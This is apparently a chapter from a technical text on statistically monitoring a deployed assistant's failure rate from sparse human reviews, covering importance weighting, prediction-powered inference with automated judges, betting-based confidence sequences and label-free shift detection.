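The guarantee depends on three requirements that Gao and colleagues set for the review. The probability of reviewing an output may depend on the output itself, the judges' scores and the whole observed history, but not on the output's label. The operator must then decide whether to review by drawing a fresh random number that is independent of the labels. Every output's chance of review must also be at least some fixed positive number.

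The operator has to know the actual probability of review, which may differ from the planned one. Suppose the review queue breaks and no conversation reaches a reviewer, while the software still records a probability of 1%. In the wealth calculation of Xu and colleagues, an unreviewed conversation counts the same as a clean review, so after 5,990 conversations the operator would have a certificate based on no labels. The version that bets only on reviewed conversations avoids this problem, which is a good practical reason to prefer it.

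Smaller errors are harder to notice. If each conversation is selected with probability 1%, more than 100 are selected on nearly half of all days. If the team has time for only 100 and drops the rest, the true review probability is about 4% lower than the recorded one, which makes the estimated risk about 4% too low. The error is larger if reviewers drop the longest conversations and those fail more often. The team could carry the excess over to the next day, or lower the selection probability to 0.8%, which would keep the number at or below 100 on about 99% of days.

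The operator must also fix each conversation's review probability before anyone sees its label. Suppose a reviewer finds a glaring failure, and the operator decides the conversation would have been reviewed anyway and changes its recorded probability from 1% to 100%. The conversation's weight then falls from 100 to 1. If the operator did this for every failure the reviewers found, a system with a risk of 6% would appear to have a risk of about 0.06%.

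The coin must also be independent of the outcome, given the information available to the software when it set the probability. If users delete half of all failed conversations before a reviewer can open them, and never delete good ones, a true risk of 8% will look like 4%. Complaints can inflate the estimate. Suppose users complain about a third of failures, and every complaint is reviewed in addition to the conversations selected by the 1% coin. A failure then has a 34% chance of review, and if that chance is recorded as 1%, a true risk of 3.9% will be estimated as 133%.

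Complaints are easy to handle if they arrive before the random draw that decides whether an output is reviewed. The operator can treat the complaint as part of the output and set that output's review probability to 100%, which gives it a weight of 1. Deletions are harder to handle because their probability is unknown. Labels that go missing for unknown reasons need other methods.

### Outputs that nobody ever reviews

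If some outputs have no chance of review, the operator cannot determine the risk, however many of the other outputs reviewers label. Suppose reviewers check only flagged conversations and find failures that make up 3.0% of all conversations. If the remaining 90% of conversations, which are unflagged, are all good, the risk is 3%. If they are all bad, it is 93%, but the operator sees the same data in both cases. Waudby-Smith and colleagues therefore exclude rules that always take the same action in the same situation. "Review the 100 most suspicious conversations each day" is such a rule, because each conversation's chance of review is either 0 or 1.

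Such a rule can still justify an alarm. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* proves an exact condition for a monitor that reviews everything in a fixed region $B$ and nothing outside it. The monitor can distinguish an excessive risk from a safe one if and only if

$$E\bigl[L\cdot\mathbf 1\{X\in B\}\bigr]>\tau ,$$

that is, if failures inside the region alone, as a share of all outputs, exceed the limit. If they do not, a system with the same behaviour inside the region and no failures outside it would be safe and would produce identical data. If they do, every possible system that fits the data is over the limit.

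Failures in the flagged region currently make up 3.0% of all conversations, which does not meet this condition when the limit is 5%. A monitor that reviewed only flagged conversations could not justify an alarm even if half of all unflagged conversations began to fail. But if the failure rate of flagged conversations doubled to 60%, their failures would make up 6.0% of all conversations, and the monitor could justify an alarm without reviewing any others.

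Random review within the region is enough. If all 100 daily reviews go to flagged conversations, the alarm takes about three days at the best bet's average growth rate, compared with about nine days under uniform review. But the monitor then cannot detect any change among the other 90% of conversations.

To certify a low risk, the operator must make the opposite assumption, that all unreviewed outputs fail. Zhou and colleagues derive a similar condition for their tests: an item can have zero probability of being labelled without harming the test if the value assumed for it is the one least favourable to the conclusion. Suppose a confidentiality agreement bars reviewers from 2% of the assistant's conversations. The operator can still certify a total risk below 5% by showing that failures among the rest make up less than 3% of all conversations. If reviewers could never see the 9,000 unflagged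 conversations, the operator could not certify a risk below 90%.

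## Adding an automated judge without trusting it

Under uniform review, importance weighting does not use the automated judge. It counts an unreviewed conversation as zero, even though the judge has already predicted a loss for it. A *prediction-powered estimate* takes the average of the judge's predictions over all conversations and corrects it with the errors that reviewers find. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method under this name for scientists who have few measurements but many machine predictions. The method assumes nothing about how good the predictions are.

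### The judge's average plus a correction

Write $g(X)$ for the judge's predicted loss, a number from 0 to 1. With the review coin $Z$ and the review probability $q(X)$ as before, the estimate replaces each loss by

$$\hat L = g(X)+\frac{Z}{q(X)}\bigl(L-g(X)\bigr)$$

and averages the results. Suppose the judge predicts 0.3 for flagged conversations and 0.01 for unflagged ones, and every conversation has a 1% chance of review. An unreviewed flagged conversation contributes 0.3. If a reviewer checks it and finds a failure, it contributes $0.3+100\times0.7=70.3$. If the reviewer finds that it was fine, it contributes $0.3-100\times0.3=-29.7$.

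These values lie far outside the range of a loss, but their average is right. By the same argument as for plain importance weighting,

$$E[\hat L\mid X,L]=g(X)+\frac{q(X)}{q(X)}\bigl(L-g(X)\bigr)=L,$$

and therefore $E[\hat L]=R$. The prediction cancels, so this holds for any judge whose prediction does not depend on the coin or the label.

A judge might get the flags backwards and predict certain failure for the 9,000 unflagged conversations and no failure for the 1,000 flagged ones. Its average prediction is then 90%. Each day it predicts 8,910 failures that don't happen and misses 300 that do, so the correction averages −86.1 percentage points. Adding this to the average prediction gives the true failure rate of 3.9%.

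A judge can also go out of date. In the earlier case where an update raises the failure rate of unflagged conversations to 5%, a judge that still predicts 1% for them has the same average prediction as before, 3.9%. But the reviewers' corrections now add 3.6 points on average, which brings the estimate to the true rate of 7.5%.

Gao and colleagues tested this in simulations with three faulty judges at a time. They raised all the judges' scores, then made the judges' errors highly correlated (0.82), then made all three misread an important feature on about 8% of items. In each case, their confidence sequences kept their nominal coverage.

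### What a good judge saves and a bad one costs

The judge does affect the width of the interval. For a given output and loss, the coin adds a variance of $(L-g)^2(1-q)/q$, so

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat L)=\mathrm{Var}(L)+E\left[\frac{1-q(X)}{q(X)}\bigl(L-g(X)\bigr)^2\right].$$

Under uniform 1% review, the variance is $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ plus 99 times the judge's mean squared error. The table gives this variance for five judges. The last column gives the time to certify that the risk is below 5% if the wealth described below grows at its average rate under the best fixed bet.

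| Prediction for flagged / unflagged conversations | Variance per conversation | Standard error after one day | Days to a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 (plain importance weighting) | 3.90 | 1.97 points | 23 |
| 0.039 / 0.039 | 3.75 | 1.94 points | 22 |
| 0.3 / 0.01 | 3.00 | 1.73 points | 17 |
| 1 / 0 | 7.86 | 2.80 points | 36 |
| 0 / 1 | 91.2 | 9.55 points | about 450 |

A constant prediction of 3.9% contains no information about individual conversations, but it still reduces the variance slightly. Under plain weighting, daily variation in the number of reviews adds noise, and predicting the average removes nearly all of it. This reduction doesn't require a judge, so the judge's contribution should be measured against the constant prediction's variance of 3.75. Knowing each group's failure rate lowers that to 3.00, a 20% reduction, so the operator could reach the same precision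 with 80 reviews a day instead of 100. The saving is modest even though this judge predicts both rates perfectly, and the next section explains what limits it.

The judge in the fourth row uses the same flags but treats each one as a certain failure. Since 70% of flagged conversations are fine, most reviews of them produce a large correction, and the variance is more than twice what it would be with no judge. So an operator should check how often a judge's raw verdicts are right before using them in the estimate.

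### Scaling the judge's predictions

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) deal with this problem in *PPI++* by multiplying the predictions by a tuning factor. They call it $\lambda$, but we write $\eta$ because $\lambda$ already stands for the bet. For $n$ reviewed outputs and $N$ unreviewed ones, with raw predictions $f$, the estimate is

$$\hat R_\eta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n L_i+\eta\left(\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N f(\tilde X_j)-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n f(X_i)\right),$$

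where $\tilde X_j$ is the $j$-th unreviewed output. With $\eta=0$ this is the ordinary average of the labels, and with $\eta=1$ it takes the judge's predictions at face value. Any fixed $\eta$ gives an unbiased estimate, since the two averages of $f$ have the same expected value. The variance is

$$\frac1n\left[\mathrm{Var}(L)-2\eta\,\mathrm{Cov}(L,f)+\eta^2\left(1+\frac nN\right)\mathrm{Var}(f)\right],$$

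which is smallest at

$$\eta^*=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(L,f)}{(1+n/N)\,\mathrm{Var}(f)} .$$

For the judge that predicts 1 for flagged conversations and 0 for the rest, the covariance is 0.0261 and the variance of the predictions is 0.09, so $\eta^*$ is about 0.29, almost exactly the difference between the two groups' failure rates. This factor reduces the variance per conversation from 7.86 to about 3.0, which makes the crude flags as useful as the exact group rates. The backwards judge becomes equally useful with an $\eta^*$ of about −0.29.

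In simulations, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic estimated the mean of normally distributed labels with variance 1, using predictions that equalled the label plus noise. We can calculate each estimate's variance if we ignore the small error in the average over 10,000 unlabelled cases. Compared with using the labels alone, taking the predictions at face value leaves the variance unchanged when the noise also has variance 1, and tuning halves it. When the noise has variance 4, taking the predictions at face value quadruples the variance, while tuning still reduces it by a fifth. The simulations showed the same pattern, and the tuned estimate was essentially never worse than either alternative.

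With a review coin, a constant offset in the judge's predictions also adds variance. If a judge correctly predicts the difference between the groups but is 15 points too harsh on every conversation, the variance rises from 3.0 to 5.2. Gao and colleagues therefore learn both a scale and an offset, and they show that such errors add no variance once both are right. When they multiplied a judge's predictions by 0.6 and added 0.15, their method needed fewer labels to reach narrow intervals than bets that used the distorted predictions directly.

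### What may be learned from past labels

The best $\eta$ depends on a covariance that the operator doesn't know. PPI++ estimates it from the same labels that enter the average. This reuse makes no difference in the limit of many labels, which is the only case where PPI++ guarantees correct coverage. Betting requires a guarantee at every sample size, so $\eta$ must be predictable, like the bet itself.

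Using the same labels to train the judge and to test it can bias the estimate. Suppose reviewers check 100 conversations and find four failures. The operator retrains the judge on these 100 labels, and it memorises them but predicts no failure for every other conversation. If the operator then recomputes the day's estimate with the new judge, all the corrections are zero, because the judge is right about every conversation that reviewers checked. The estimate is therefore the judge's average, 4 failures in 10,000 conversations, or 0.04%.

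The memorising judge is harmless if the operator starts using it the next day, because it then predicts 0 for new conversations and the estimate reduces to plain importance weighting. More generally, a label may influence the judge, the tuning factor, the review probabilities and the bets for all *later* outputs, but the operator must not change earlier terms. For example, an operator who tries ten prompts for the judge and keeps the one that agrees best with past labels may use that prompt from then on, but not to recalculate last week's estimate.

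*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists as a core assumption that the predictor is independent of the data used for inference. Analysts usually meet this assumption by setting some labels aside for training, but those labels then can't contribute to the estimate. Working in time order lets every label serve both purposes, because it first corrects the judge as it was when the output arrived and then helps train the next version. Gao and colleagues prove that learning the best combination of judges from past labels yields, to a first approximation, as much evidence as knowing it from the start.

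Adding judges cannot raise the lowest variance attainable with a given number of reviews. But the operator has to learn how to combine them, and with only about four failures a day among the reviewed conversations, a large set of judges could easily add more noise than information.

### Betting with the judge's predictions

Xu and colleagues put the corrected loss into the betting wealth for a certificate:

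$$W_t=\prod_{i=1}^{t}\left(1+\lambda_i\left(\theta-g_i(X_i)-\frac{Z_i}{q_i(X_i)}\bigl(L_i-g_i(X_i)\bigr)\right)\right).$$

The prediction $g_i(X_i)$ may depend on the current output, but the judge that makes it and the bet must both be predictable. Given the past, the corrected loss has mean $R_i$, so the earlier proof for full labels still applies. A bad judge slows growth for a safe system, but it can't raise the probability of a false certificate above $\alpha$.

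Adding a judge does not change the cap on bets. The worst case is a failure to which the judge assigned probability zero, on an output with the smallest review probability, so the bet must still be at most $1/(1/q-\theta)$.

One special case is already familiar. If the "judge" predicts exactly $\theta$ for every output, the factor becomes

$$1+\lambda_i\frac{Z_i}{q_i(X_i)}(\theta-L_i),$$

which is the earlier bet that leaves the wealth unchanged when nobody reviews a conversation. It removes the same noise as the constant prediction in the table.

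Xu and colleagues prove that the best prediction is the expected loss given everything known about the output. They derive this from a lower bound on the growth of log wealth, which any other prediction reduces in proportion to its squared error. The predictions may come from the system being monitored. For example, a classifier that gives 80% to its chosen answer implicitly predicts a 20% chance of error. If the classifier is overconfident, the certificate will take longer, but the guarantee still holds.

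A judge could delay an alarm by forcing smaller bets. Without a judge, the weighted loss is never negative, so the bet needs no cap beyond $1/\tau$. With a judge, the corrected loss can be very negative. If the judge is certain of a failure and the reviewer finds none, the corrected loss at a 1% review probability is −99. With a limit of 5%, this caps the bet at about 0.01. If the failure rate jumped to 20%, the best bet without a judge would be about 0.03, which is above that cap.

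A simple remedy is to limit the predictions. If the operator replaces every prediction above 0.3 with 0.3, the corrected loss cannot fall below −29.7, and the cap rises to about 0.034. Zhang and colleagues instead use corrected losses to bound the running average, a method discussed later with the speed of detection.

### Prediction-powered e-values

Csillag, Struchiner and Goedert (2025) generalise this idea in *Prediction-Powered E-Values*. An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis is true, such as a bettor's wealth at a given moment. Their method works for any e-value that is a product of factors $e_i(L_i)$, where each factor stays between known positive bounds $a_i$ and $b_i$. For each output, the operator does the following:

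1. Fix the factor $e_i$, the judge and the review rule, using only past data.
2. Obtain the judge's prediction $g$ for the new output and flip the review coin, which selects the output with probability $q$.
3. If the coin does not select the output, multiply the wealth by $e_i(g)$, as if the prediction were the true loss.
4. If the coin selects it, obtain the label and multiply the wealth by
$$\frac{e_i(L)-(1-q)\,e_i(g)}{q}.$$
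5. Retrain the judge or change the review rule for later outputs, if desired.

For a given output and label, the average multiplier is

$$(1-q)\,e_i(g)+q\cdot\frac{e_i(L)-(1-q)\,e_i(g)}{q}=e_i(L),$$

the factor that the operator would have used with every label in hand. Step 4 takes back what step 3 gives away on average, so the wealth remains valid evidence even if the judge is far too optimistic.

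The wealth must also never become negative. The multiplier in step 4 is smallest when the label gives the lowest possible factor, $a_i$, and the prediction gives the highest, $b_i$. It is then non-negative only if

$$q\ge 1-\frac{a_i}{b_i}.$$

This is a floor on the review probability, whereas Xu and colleagues put a cap on the bet. For the betting wealth, the two conditions are the same. With $e(L)=1+\lambda(\theta-L)$, the lowest factor is $a=1-\lambda(1-\theta)$ and the highest is $b=1+\lambda\theta$, so

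$$1-\frac ab=\frac{b-a}{b}=\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda\theta}.$$

Rearranging the cap $\lambda\le 1/(1/q-\theta)$ gives the same condition, $q\ge\lambda/(1+\lambda\theta)$. The wealth processes are also the same, because this $e$ is a linear function of $L$, and substituting it into steps 3 and 4 gives the formula of Xu and colleagues.

With a 5% limit, the largest bet allowed for fully labelled data raises the floor on the review probability to 100%. Half that bet still requires people to review at least 51% of conversations.

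Csillag and colleagues tried the method in four settings:

- **Diabetes:** They estimated how common diabetes is from health surveys, with true diagnoses for 1% of people. Their interval was narrower than one based on the labels alone. It was also narrower than the original prediction-powered interval, which had to reserve some labels for training. An interval that simply trusted the predictions was very narrow and missed the true value.
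- **Forest cover:** They monitored a model that classifies forest types, with labels for 0.5% of cases. When they gradually corrupted the data, their alarm came much sooner than one that used only the labels. Trusting the predictions gave an even earlier alarm, but a false one, because the risk had not yet passed the limit.
- **Sudden change:** When they introduced an abrupt change into the forest data, their method located it accurately. The method that used only labels found no change.
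- **Causes:** In simulated data on six variables, three of them costly to measure, they looked for causal links with a 10% labelling budget. They found over half of the links, as many as the same procedure found with all the data. With the labelled data alone, it found none.

In the two monitoring settings and the diabetes study, other choices mattered besides whether to trust or ignore the judge. The judge also kept learning from every label, so it could be useful even though the operator started with very few. These results come from particular datasets where cheap information predicts the costly label fairly well, and we can't infer from them how much an operator would save on chatbot conversations.

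### Exact and asymptotic guarantees

The guarantees of Xu, Csillag and their colleagues are exact: they hold from the first output onwards. Kilian, Cortinovis and Caron (2025) take a different approach in *Anytime-valid, Bayes-assisted, Prediction-Powered Inference*. They build an interval around the prediction-powered estimate as if its errors were normally distributed, and widen it enough to cover all looks. Their guarantee is *asymptotic*:

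$$\liminf_{m\to\infty}\;P(R\in C_t\text{ for all }t\ge m)\ge 1-\alpha .$$

So if an operator starts looking late enough, the probability of ever missing the true risk is approximately at most $\alpha$, but the theorem does not give a time that is late enough.

This matters a lot when failures are uncommon. At a failure rate of 3.9%, there is a 67% chance that the first ten reviews contain no failures. The labels then show no variation, the estimated tuning factor is zero, and the asymptotic interval is the single point 0%. An operator who checked the interval then would conclude that the system never fails. Even after 100 reviews, there is a 2% chance of having seen no failures. An exact betting interval does not collapse this way, because ten clean reviews are not enough to rule out a failure rate of 3.9%.

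The exact methods require a known positive chance of review for each output as it arrives. The asymptotic method from Kilian and colleagues can also start with a large unlabelled archive and add labelled examples as they come in, provided that both come from the same source. It doesn't need a floor on review probabilities or known bounds on the loss.

They also let the operator use a prior belief that the judge is accurate. Suppose the operator has 1,000 labels and expects the judge's average error to be within about a tenth of a standard deviation of zero. If the average error in the data is zero, the interval for it is about 5% narrower than it would be without the prior. If the average error is 0.3 standard deviations, the interval is about 34% wider. The asymptotic guarantee holds whether or not the belief is correct.

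Giving up exactness does not necessarily save labels. In simulations with a true mean of 50%, Gao and colleagues reviewed items uniformly and counted the labels needed for an interval seven percentage points wide. Their exact method needed 1,186 on average, about 30% fewer than the method of Kilian and colleagues. Part of this gain comes from combining three judges better and part from their betting method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of exactness. Still, an operator who wants to look at results from the first day and expects few failures has little reason to accept the weaker guarantee.

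### Judges that predict a set of losses

A further method drops the need to choose which outputs get labels. In *Extending Prediction-Powered Inference through Conformal Prediction*, Csillag, Struchiner and colleagues (2025) replace the judge's single prediction with a set of possible losses. *Conformal prediction* uses a separate labelled sample to make these sets large enough that they miss the true loss at only a chosen rate, say $\gamma$. For losses from 0 to 1, the average loss must then lie between

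$$E[\text{smallest loss in the set}]-\gamma\quad\text{and}\quad E[\text{largest loss in the set}]+\gamma .$$

When the set contains the true loss, its smallest member cannot exceed that loss, and when the set misses, which happens with probability $\gamma$, the error is at most 1. The same reasoning gives the upper limit. The operator can use e-values to estimate both expected values from unlabelled outputs alone. The result also keeps useful properties of the conformal method, such as privacy or tolerance of a changing data source, and the paper applies it to monitoring a deployed model.

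But the method can leave a wide range of possible risks, however many unlabelled conversations it uses. Suppose the judge flags 10% of conversations and gives the set {0, 1} for those and {0} for the rest. If 1% of the unflagged conversations fail, their sets miss the true loss, so $\gamma$ is 0.9%. The smallest losses in the sets average 0% and the largest average 10%, so the risk can be anywhere from 0% to 10.9%. That range is too wide to certify a 5% limit. The corrected estimate with a review coin uses the same flags and certifies the limit in about 17 days, because its reviewers keep measuring the judge's errors instead of allowing for the worst case.

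## What an automated judge cannot replace

In the running example, a judge given the exact failure rates of flagged and unflagged conversations reduced the number of reviews needed by only 20%. Under the right conditions, a better judge can make most human labels unnecessary, and an operator can measure a judge's error rates once and reuse them, or even monitor the system with no labels at all. But those conditions are hard to check without the labels that the operator wanted to avoid.

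### How many labels a judge can save

The number of labels a judge saves depends on the correlation $\rho$ between its predictions and the losses. With perfect tuning and unlimited unlabelled outputs, the variance of the prediction-powered estimate is $1-\rho^2$ times that of a plain average of the labels, so $n$ labels with the judge give the same precision as $n/(1-\rho^2)$ without it. For the flags in the running example, $\rho^2$ is 0.20, so 100 labels with the judge give the same precision as 125 without it. Having the judge grade more conversations would barely help, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the small number that people review.

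*Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that this factor is at most 2 if the judge is wrong at least as often as the system fails. The flags are wrong on 7.9% of conversations (7% are flagged but fine, and 0.9% are unflagged but fail). The assistant fails in 3.9% of conversations, so the limit applies.

To see where the 2 comes from, replace each verdict with the failure rate $g$ among the outputs that receive it, here 30% or 1%. The loss of such an output has variance $g(1-g)$, so the judge leaves a variance of $E[g(1-g)]$ unexplained. Now suppose the judge guessed each loss by predicting a failure with probability $g$. It would be wrong with probability $2g(1-g)$, which gives an overall error rate of $D=2E[g(1-g)]$. Dorner and colleagues show that $D$ is at least the risk $R$ if the original verdicts are wrong at least as often as the system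 fails, but right at least half the time. The losses have a total variance of $R(1-R)$, so

$$\frac{1}{1-\rho^2}=\frac{R(1-R)}{D/2}\le 2(1-R)<2 .$$

A judge can come close to this limit. If it caught every failure but also flagged one good conversation for each real failure, it would be wrong as often as the assistant. The factor would be 1.92, so 52 reviews with the judge would be as useful as 100 without it.

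Dorner and colleagues state the theorem's premises most precisely in a revised version of the paper. The theorem assumes that losses and verdicts are 0 or 1, that people review a uniform random sample, and that earlier labels don't affect which outputs they see. It also assumes that the estimate is unbiased and uses only the losses and verdicts, not a model of how these depend on the content of each output. If the judge instead gives scores between 0 and 1, the proof covers only the tuned prediction-powered estimate. Reviewing some outputs more often than others falls outside these premises and can save more labels, as the next section discusses.

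A judge that makes fewer errors than the system can also do better than a factor of 2. If it makes $\varepsilon$ times as many errors as the system, the limit rises to $2/\varepsilon$. Suppose a judge catches every failure and wrongly flags one good conversation for every ten real failures. Its limit is 20 and its actual factor is about 11. This could happen if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, such as when the judge can compare voting deadlines with an official list. But the judge must be more accurate as the assistant improves. If the assistant fails 1% of the time, the judge must be wrong less than 1% of the time for its limit to be above 2.

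These factors describe the precision of an estimate, and an exact certificate may save fewer reviews. Even with a perfect judge, certifying a flawless assistant under uniform 1% review takes about 60 reviews, because a judge does not change the cap on bets.

Dorner and colleagues also calculated the largest possible factor on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers with expert ratings. With yes-or-no verdicts, the factor exceeded 2 only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and it stayed below 2 even for some judges moderately better than the model they graded. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends only on how the judge compares with the system, so the same limit applies when a newer judge grades an equally new system.

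A judge can agree with human reviewers at a high rate and still save no labels. Suppose a judge flags 3.9% of conversations at random, matching the true failure rate. It agrees with the reviewers on 92.5% of conversations because both pass nearly everything, but its flags are uncorrelated with the losses, so they save no labels. The judge in the running example produces useful flags, yet it agrees with the reviewers on only 92.1% of conversations.

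A judge's raw verdicts can rank the worse of two systems higher. For example, suppose a judge is right 80% of the time on a yes-or-no task, and two systems answer correctly whenever the judge does. A system that is right 90% of the time agrees with the judge on 90% of questions, while one that is right 95% of the time agrees on only 85%. The better system scores lower because it correctly answers more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and each of those answers is marked as an error.

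### When there are too few labels to tune the judge

So far we have assumed that the operator knows the best tuning factor. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate what happens when the operator has to estimate it from the same small set of labels. They split the labels in half and use each half to choose the tuning factor for the other, which keeps the estimate unbiased. The judge reduces the variance through its correlation with the losses, but errors in estimating that correlation add some back.

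For normally distributed data and $n$ labels, the judge helps only if

$$|\rho|>\frac{1}{\sqrt{n/2-2}} .$$

If the operator doesn't split the labels, the threshold is $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. The flags in the running example have a correlation of 0.45, so with splitting, this rule requires about 14 labels.

But failures are rare yes-or-no events, which makes the correlation much harder to estimate. Under the exact formula of Mani and colleagues, which also covers this case, the flags reduce the variance only with more than about 80 labels. With 100 labels, a full day's reviews, they reduce it by only 4%. With 1,000, they reduce it by 19%, close to the 20% possible with perfect tuning.

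An uninformative judge multiplies the variance by $1+2/(n-2)$, where $n$ is the number of labels. This adds 11% at 20 labels and 2% at 100, a small increase that the operator may not notice. If the same labels are used to tune the judge and to estimate the error, the usual calculation always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone, even when the estimate is worse. In tests on protein data, where the predictions correlated strongly with the labels (0.81), such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time at 20 labels.

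A cautious operator could start with a constant prediction and bring in the judge after a few hundred reviews. The tuning factor can then carry over from one day to the next, so the operator doesn't have to relearn it.

### Measuring the judge's error rates once

A further shortcut is to label one sample, measure the judge's error rates on it, and use them to correct all later verdicts. Suppose the judge flags a share $s_0$ of the failures in this sample and a share $f_0$ of the good outputs. If it later flags a share $p$ of all outputs, the corrected failure rate is

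$$\hat R=\frac{p-f_0}{s_0-f_0}.$$

Rogan and Gladen proposed this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. In the running example, the judge flags 76.9% of failures, 7.3% of good conversations and 10% of conversations overall, so the formula gives the true failure rate of 3.9%. If the judge's error rates never changed, the operator would need no more labels.

Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derived the error when these rates do change. They study AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, and a judge that reads the record of those steps. Their formula concerns success rates. For failures, if the judge now flags shares $s$ of bad outputs and $f$ of good ones, the corrected rate settles at $R+B$, where

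$$B=\frac{R(s-s_0)+(1-R)(f-f_0)}{s_0-f_0}.$$

This follows from substituting the new flag rate, $p=sR+f(1-R)$, into the correction. The bias disappears only if the two terms in the numerator are both zero or cancel each other.

Suppose an update makes the assistant's failures harder to spot, so that the judge catches 50% of them instead of 76.9%. If the true failure rate rises to 6% at the same time, the corrected rate will be 3.7%. The operator will think the assistant has improved slightly when its failure rate has exceeded the 5% limit. False flags can also inflate the corrected rate, which goes up by nearly three percentage points if the share of good conversations that the judge flags goes up by two.

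This can happen even if the judge doesn't change. If it is better at some kinds of output than others, its average error rates depend on the mix. Ameur and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of expert labels for web agents, in which three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest records but only 18% to 48% among the longest. Correcting success rates with error rates from other agents left them off by between −18.6 and +9.7 percentage points. These figures come from real agents, but Ameur and colleagues did not rerun the analysis, and it doesn't show that length itself causes the errors.

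Running the judge several times may not help. If a judge catches 80% of failures in short conversations and 40% in long ones, a majority vote of three independent runs catches about 90% and 35%, respectively. Repetition makes the judge more consistent, which raises its error rate where it is usually wrong.

Ameur and colleagues compared the reused correction with prediction-powered estimates based on random audits. They used a partly synthetic benchmark of four agents, which they ran 250 times. The reused correction used the judge's exact error rates on the calibration sample, so all of its remaining bias came from applying those rates to other agents.

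| Method | Largest bias for any agent | Average coverage of 95% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Reused correction | 24.5 points | 1.6% |
| Uniform random audits | below 0.3 points | 93.9% |
| Audits weighted towards uncertain cases | below 0.3 points | 95.0% |

The reused correction never ranked all four agents correctly.

An operator could try to fix this by measuring the judge's error rates separately for each kind of output. In a simulation, Ameur and colleagues divided agents' records into 48 kinds by length, task and use of tools. They counted a kind as covered if it had at least five labelled successes and five labelled failures. With 600 calibration labels, the covered kinds made up 21% of the records to be judged, and the average error was 18.8 points. With 4,800 labels, they made up about 80%, but the average error was still 7.7 points. Random audits of 12% of the records had average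 errors of 1.8 to 2.0 points throughout.

How the audits were distributed mattered much less. In another simulation, uniform audits had a variance 7.7% above the minimum possible. A rule that first ran a pilot audit to learn where labels were least predictable barely improved on this with 20,000 records (7.6% above the minimum), but with 500,000 its variance was within 1.8% of the minimum. The possible gain is larger when some groups of outputs are much less predictable than others, as in the running example.

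Random audits still need intervals that remain valid when checked repeatedly. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of 3,000 records and checked the intervals after every record. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 53.5% of streams, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence built from bets. The confidence sequence was wider on average than the ordinary intervals at the last check, and it requires the agent's success rate to stay constant.

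All these comparisons used simulated or partly synthetic data, and Ameur and colleagues say tests with real agents and live judges are still needed. But the bias formula is a mathematical result, and the simulations mainly illustrate how large the bias can get.

### Monitoring with no labels

If three judges are each better than chance and make independent errors on any given kind of output, the way their verdicts vary together is enough to work out the failure rate and each judge's error rates without labels. Ameur and colleagues prove this, but when they made the simulated judges' errors more dependent, the average error of the label-free estimate rose from 0.9 to 3.4 points, while that of a 10% random audit stayed below 1 point. Judges built on the same underlying model are likely to miss some of the same failures, and if all three do, their agreement will make the failure rate look lower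 than it is.

Other methods use labels from before launch and try to detect a later rise in failures without new ones. To see how, split the failure rate into parts:

$$R=F-a+m .$$

Here $F$ is the share of outputs that the judge flags, $a$ is the share that are flagged but fine, and $m$ is the share that are unflagged but fail. After launch, the operator can observe only $F$.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the running average of $a$ never exceeds its value before launch, $a_0$. The average failure rate is then at least the average of $F$ minus $a_0$, since $m$ cannot be negative. In the running example, where $a_0$ is 7%, if the judge began to flag 14% of conversations instead of 10%, the failure rate would be at least 7%, and the operator could raise an alarm without new labels. The full method allows for uncertainty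 in $F$ and $a_0$ much as supervised risk monitoring does, and it has the same kind of false-alarm guarantee.

The judge here is a second model that predicts the first one's errors. It only has to separate large errors from small ones, so it doesn't need to be very accurate. Amoukou and colleagues used labelled data to choose the cutoffs for "large" and "flagged" so that few flags would be false. They tested the method on income predictions from US census data, applying models trained on one state in 2014 to other states and years. It detected 48% of the harmful changes, and about 2% of its alarms were false. A monitor that averaged the predicted errors detected 1% of the harmful changes.

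Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, extend this approach to models that keep adjusting themselves to unlabelled data. In place of a second model, they use the classifier's own uncertainty, which is 1 minus the probability it gives to its chosen answer. They also relax the assumption. For losses of 0 and 1, extra false flags are now acceptable as long as missed failures make up for them on average:

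$$\text{average of } a\;\le\; a_0+\text{average of } m .$$

This is exactly the condition under which $F-a_0$ stays a valid lower bound on the average failure rate.

In image tests by Schirmer and colleagues, the monitor detected a classifier that had adapted too aggressively and gave every picture the same label. The assumption mostly held, apart from small violations early on, but it failed throughout one test in which a model that did not adapt faced heavily distorted images. For methods that adjust only a classifier's last layer, the bound based on uncertainty was too loose to raise an alarm, and another signal worked better. Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that checking the assumption requires labels from the live system.

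Either assumption can easily fail without the operator knowing. Suppose users start asking a new kind of medical question, which the assistant answers well but the judge always flags. If these questions raise the flagged share from 10% to 14%, the operator will see the same data as in the earlier alarm, even though the failure rate has not gone up.

D3M, a method from Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels*, looks for disagreement instead. It works in three steps:

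1. Train a classifier whose last layer is probabilistic, so that one can draw many slightly different versions of it that all fit the training data.
2. On repeated samples of familiar data, record how much the most dissenting version disagrees with the main predictions.
3. Raise an alarm if the disagreement on a new batch is higher than in all but a share $\alpha$ of those samples.

If the batch resembles the familiar data, the probability of a false alarm is at most about $\alpha$. This guarantee covers one batch, so if an operator tests a batch every day, the chance of at least one false alarm grows, as described at the start.

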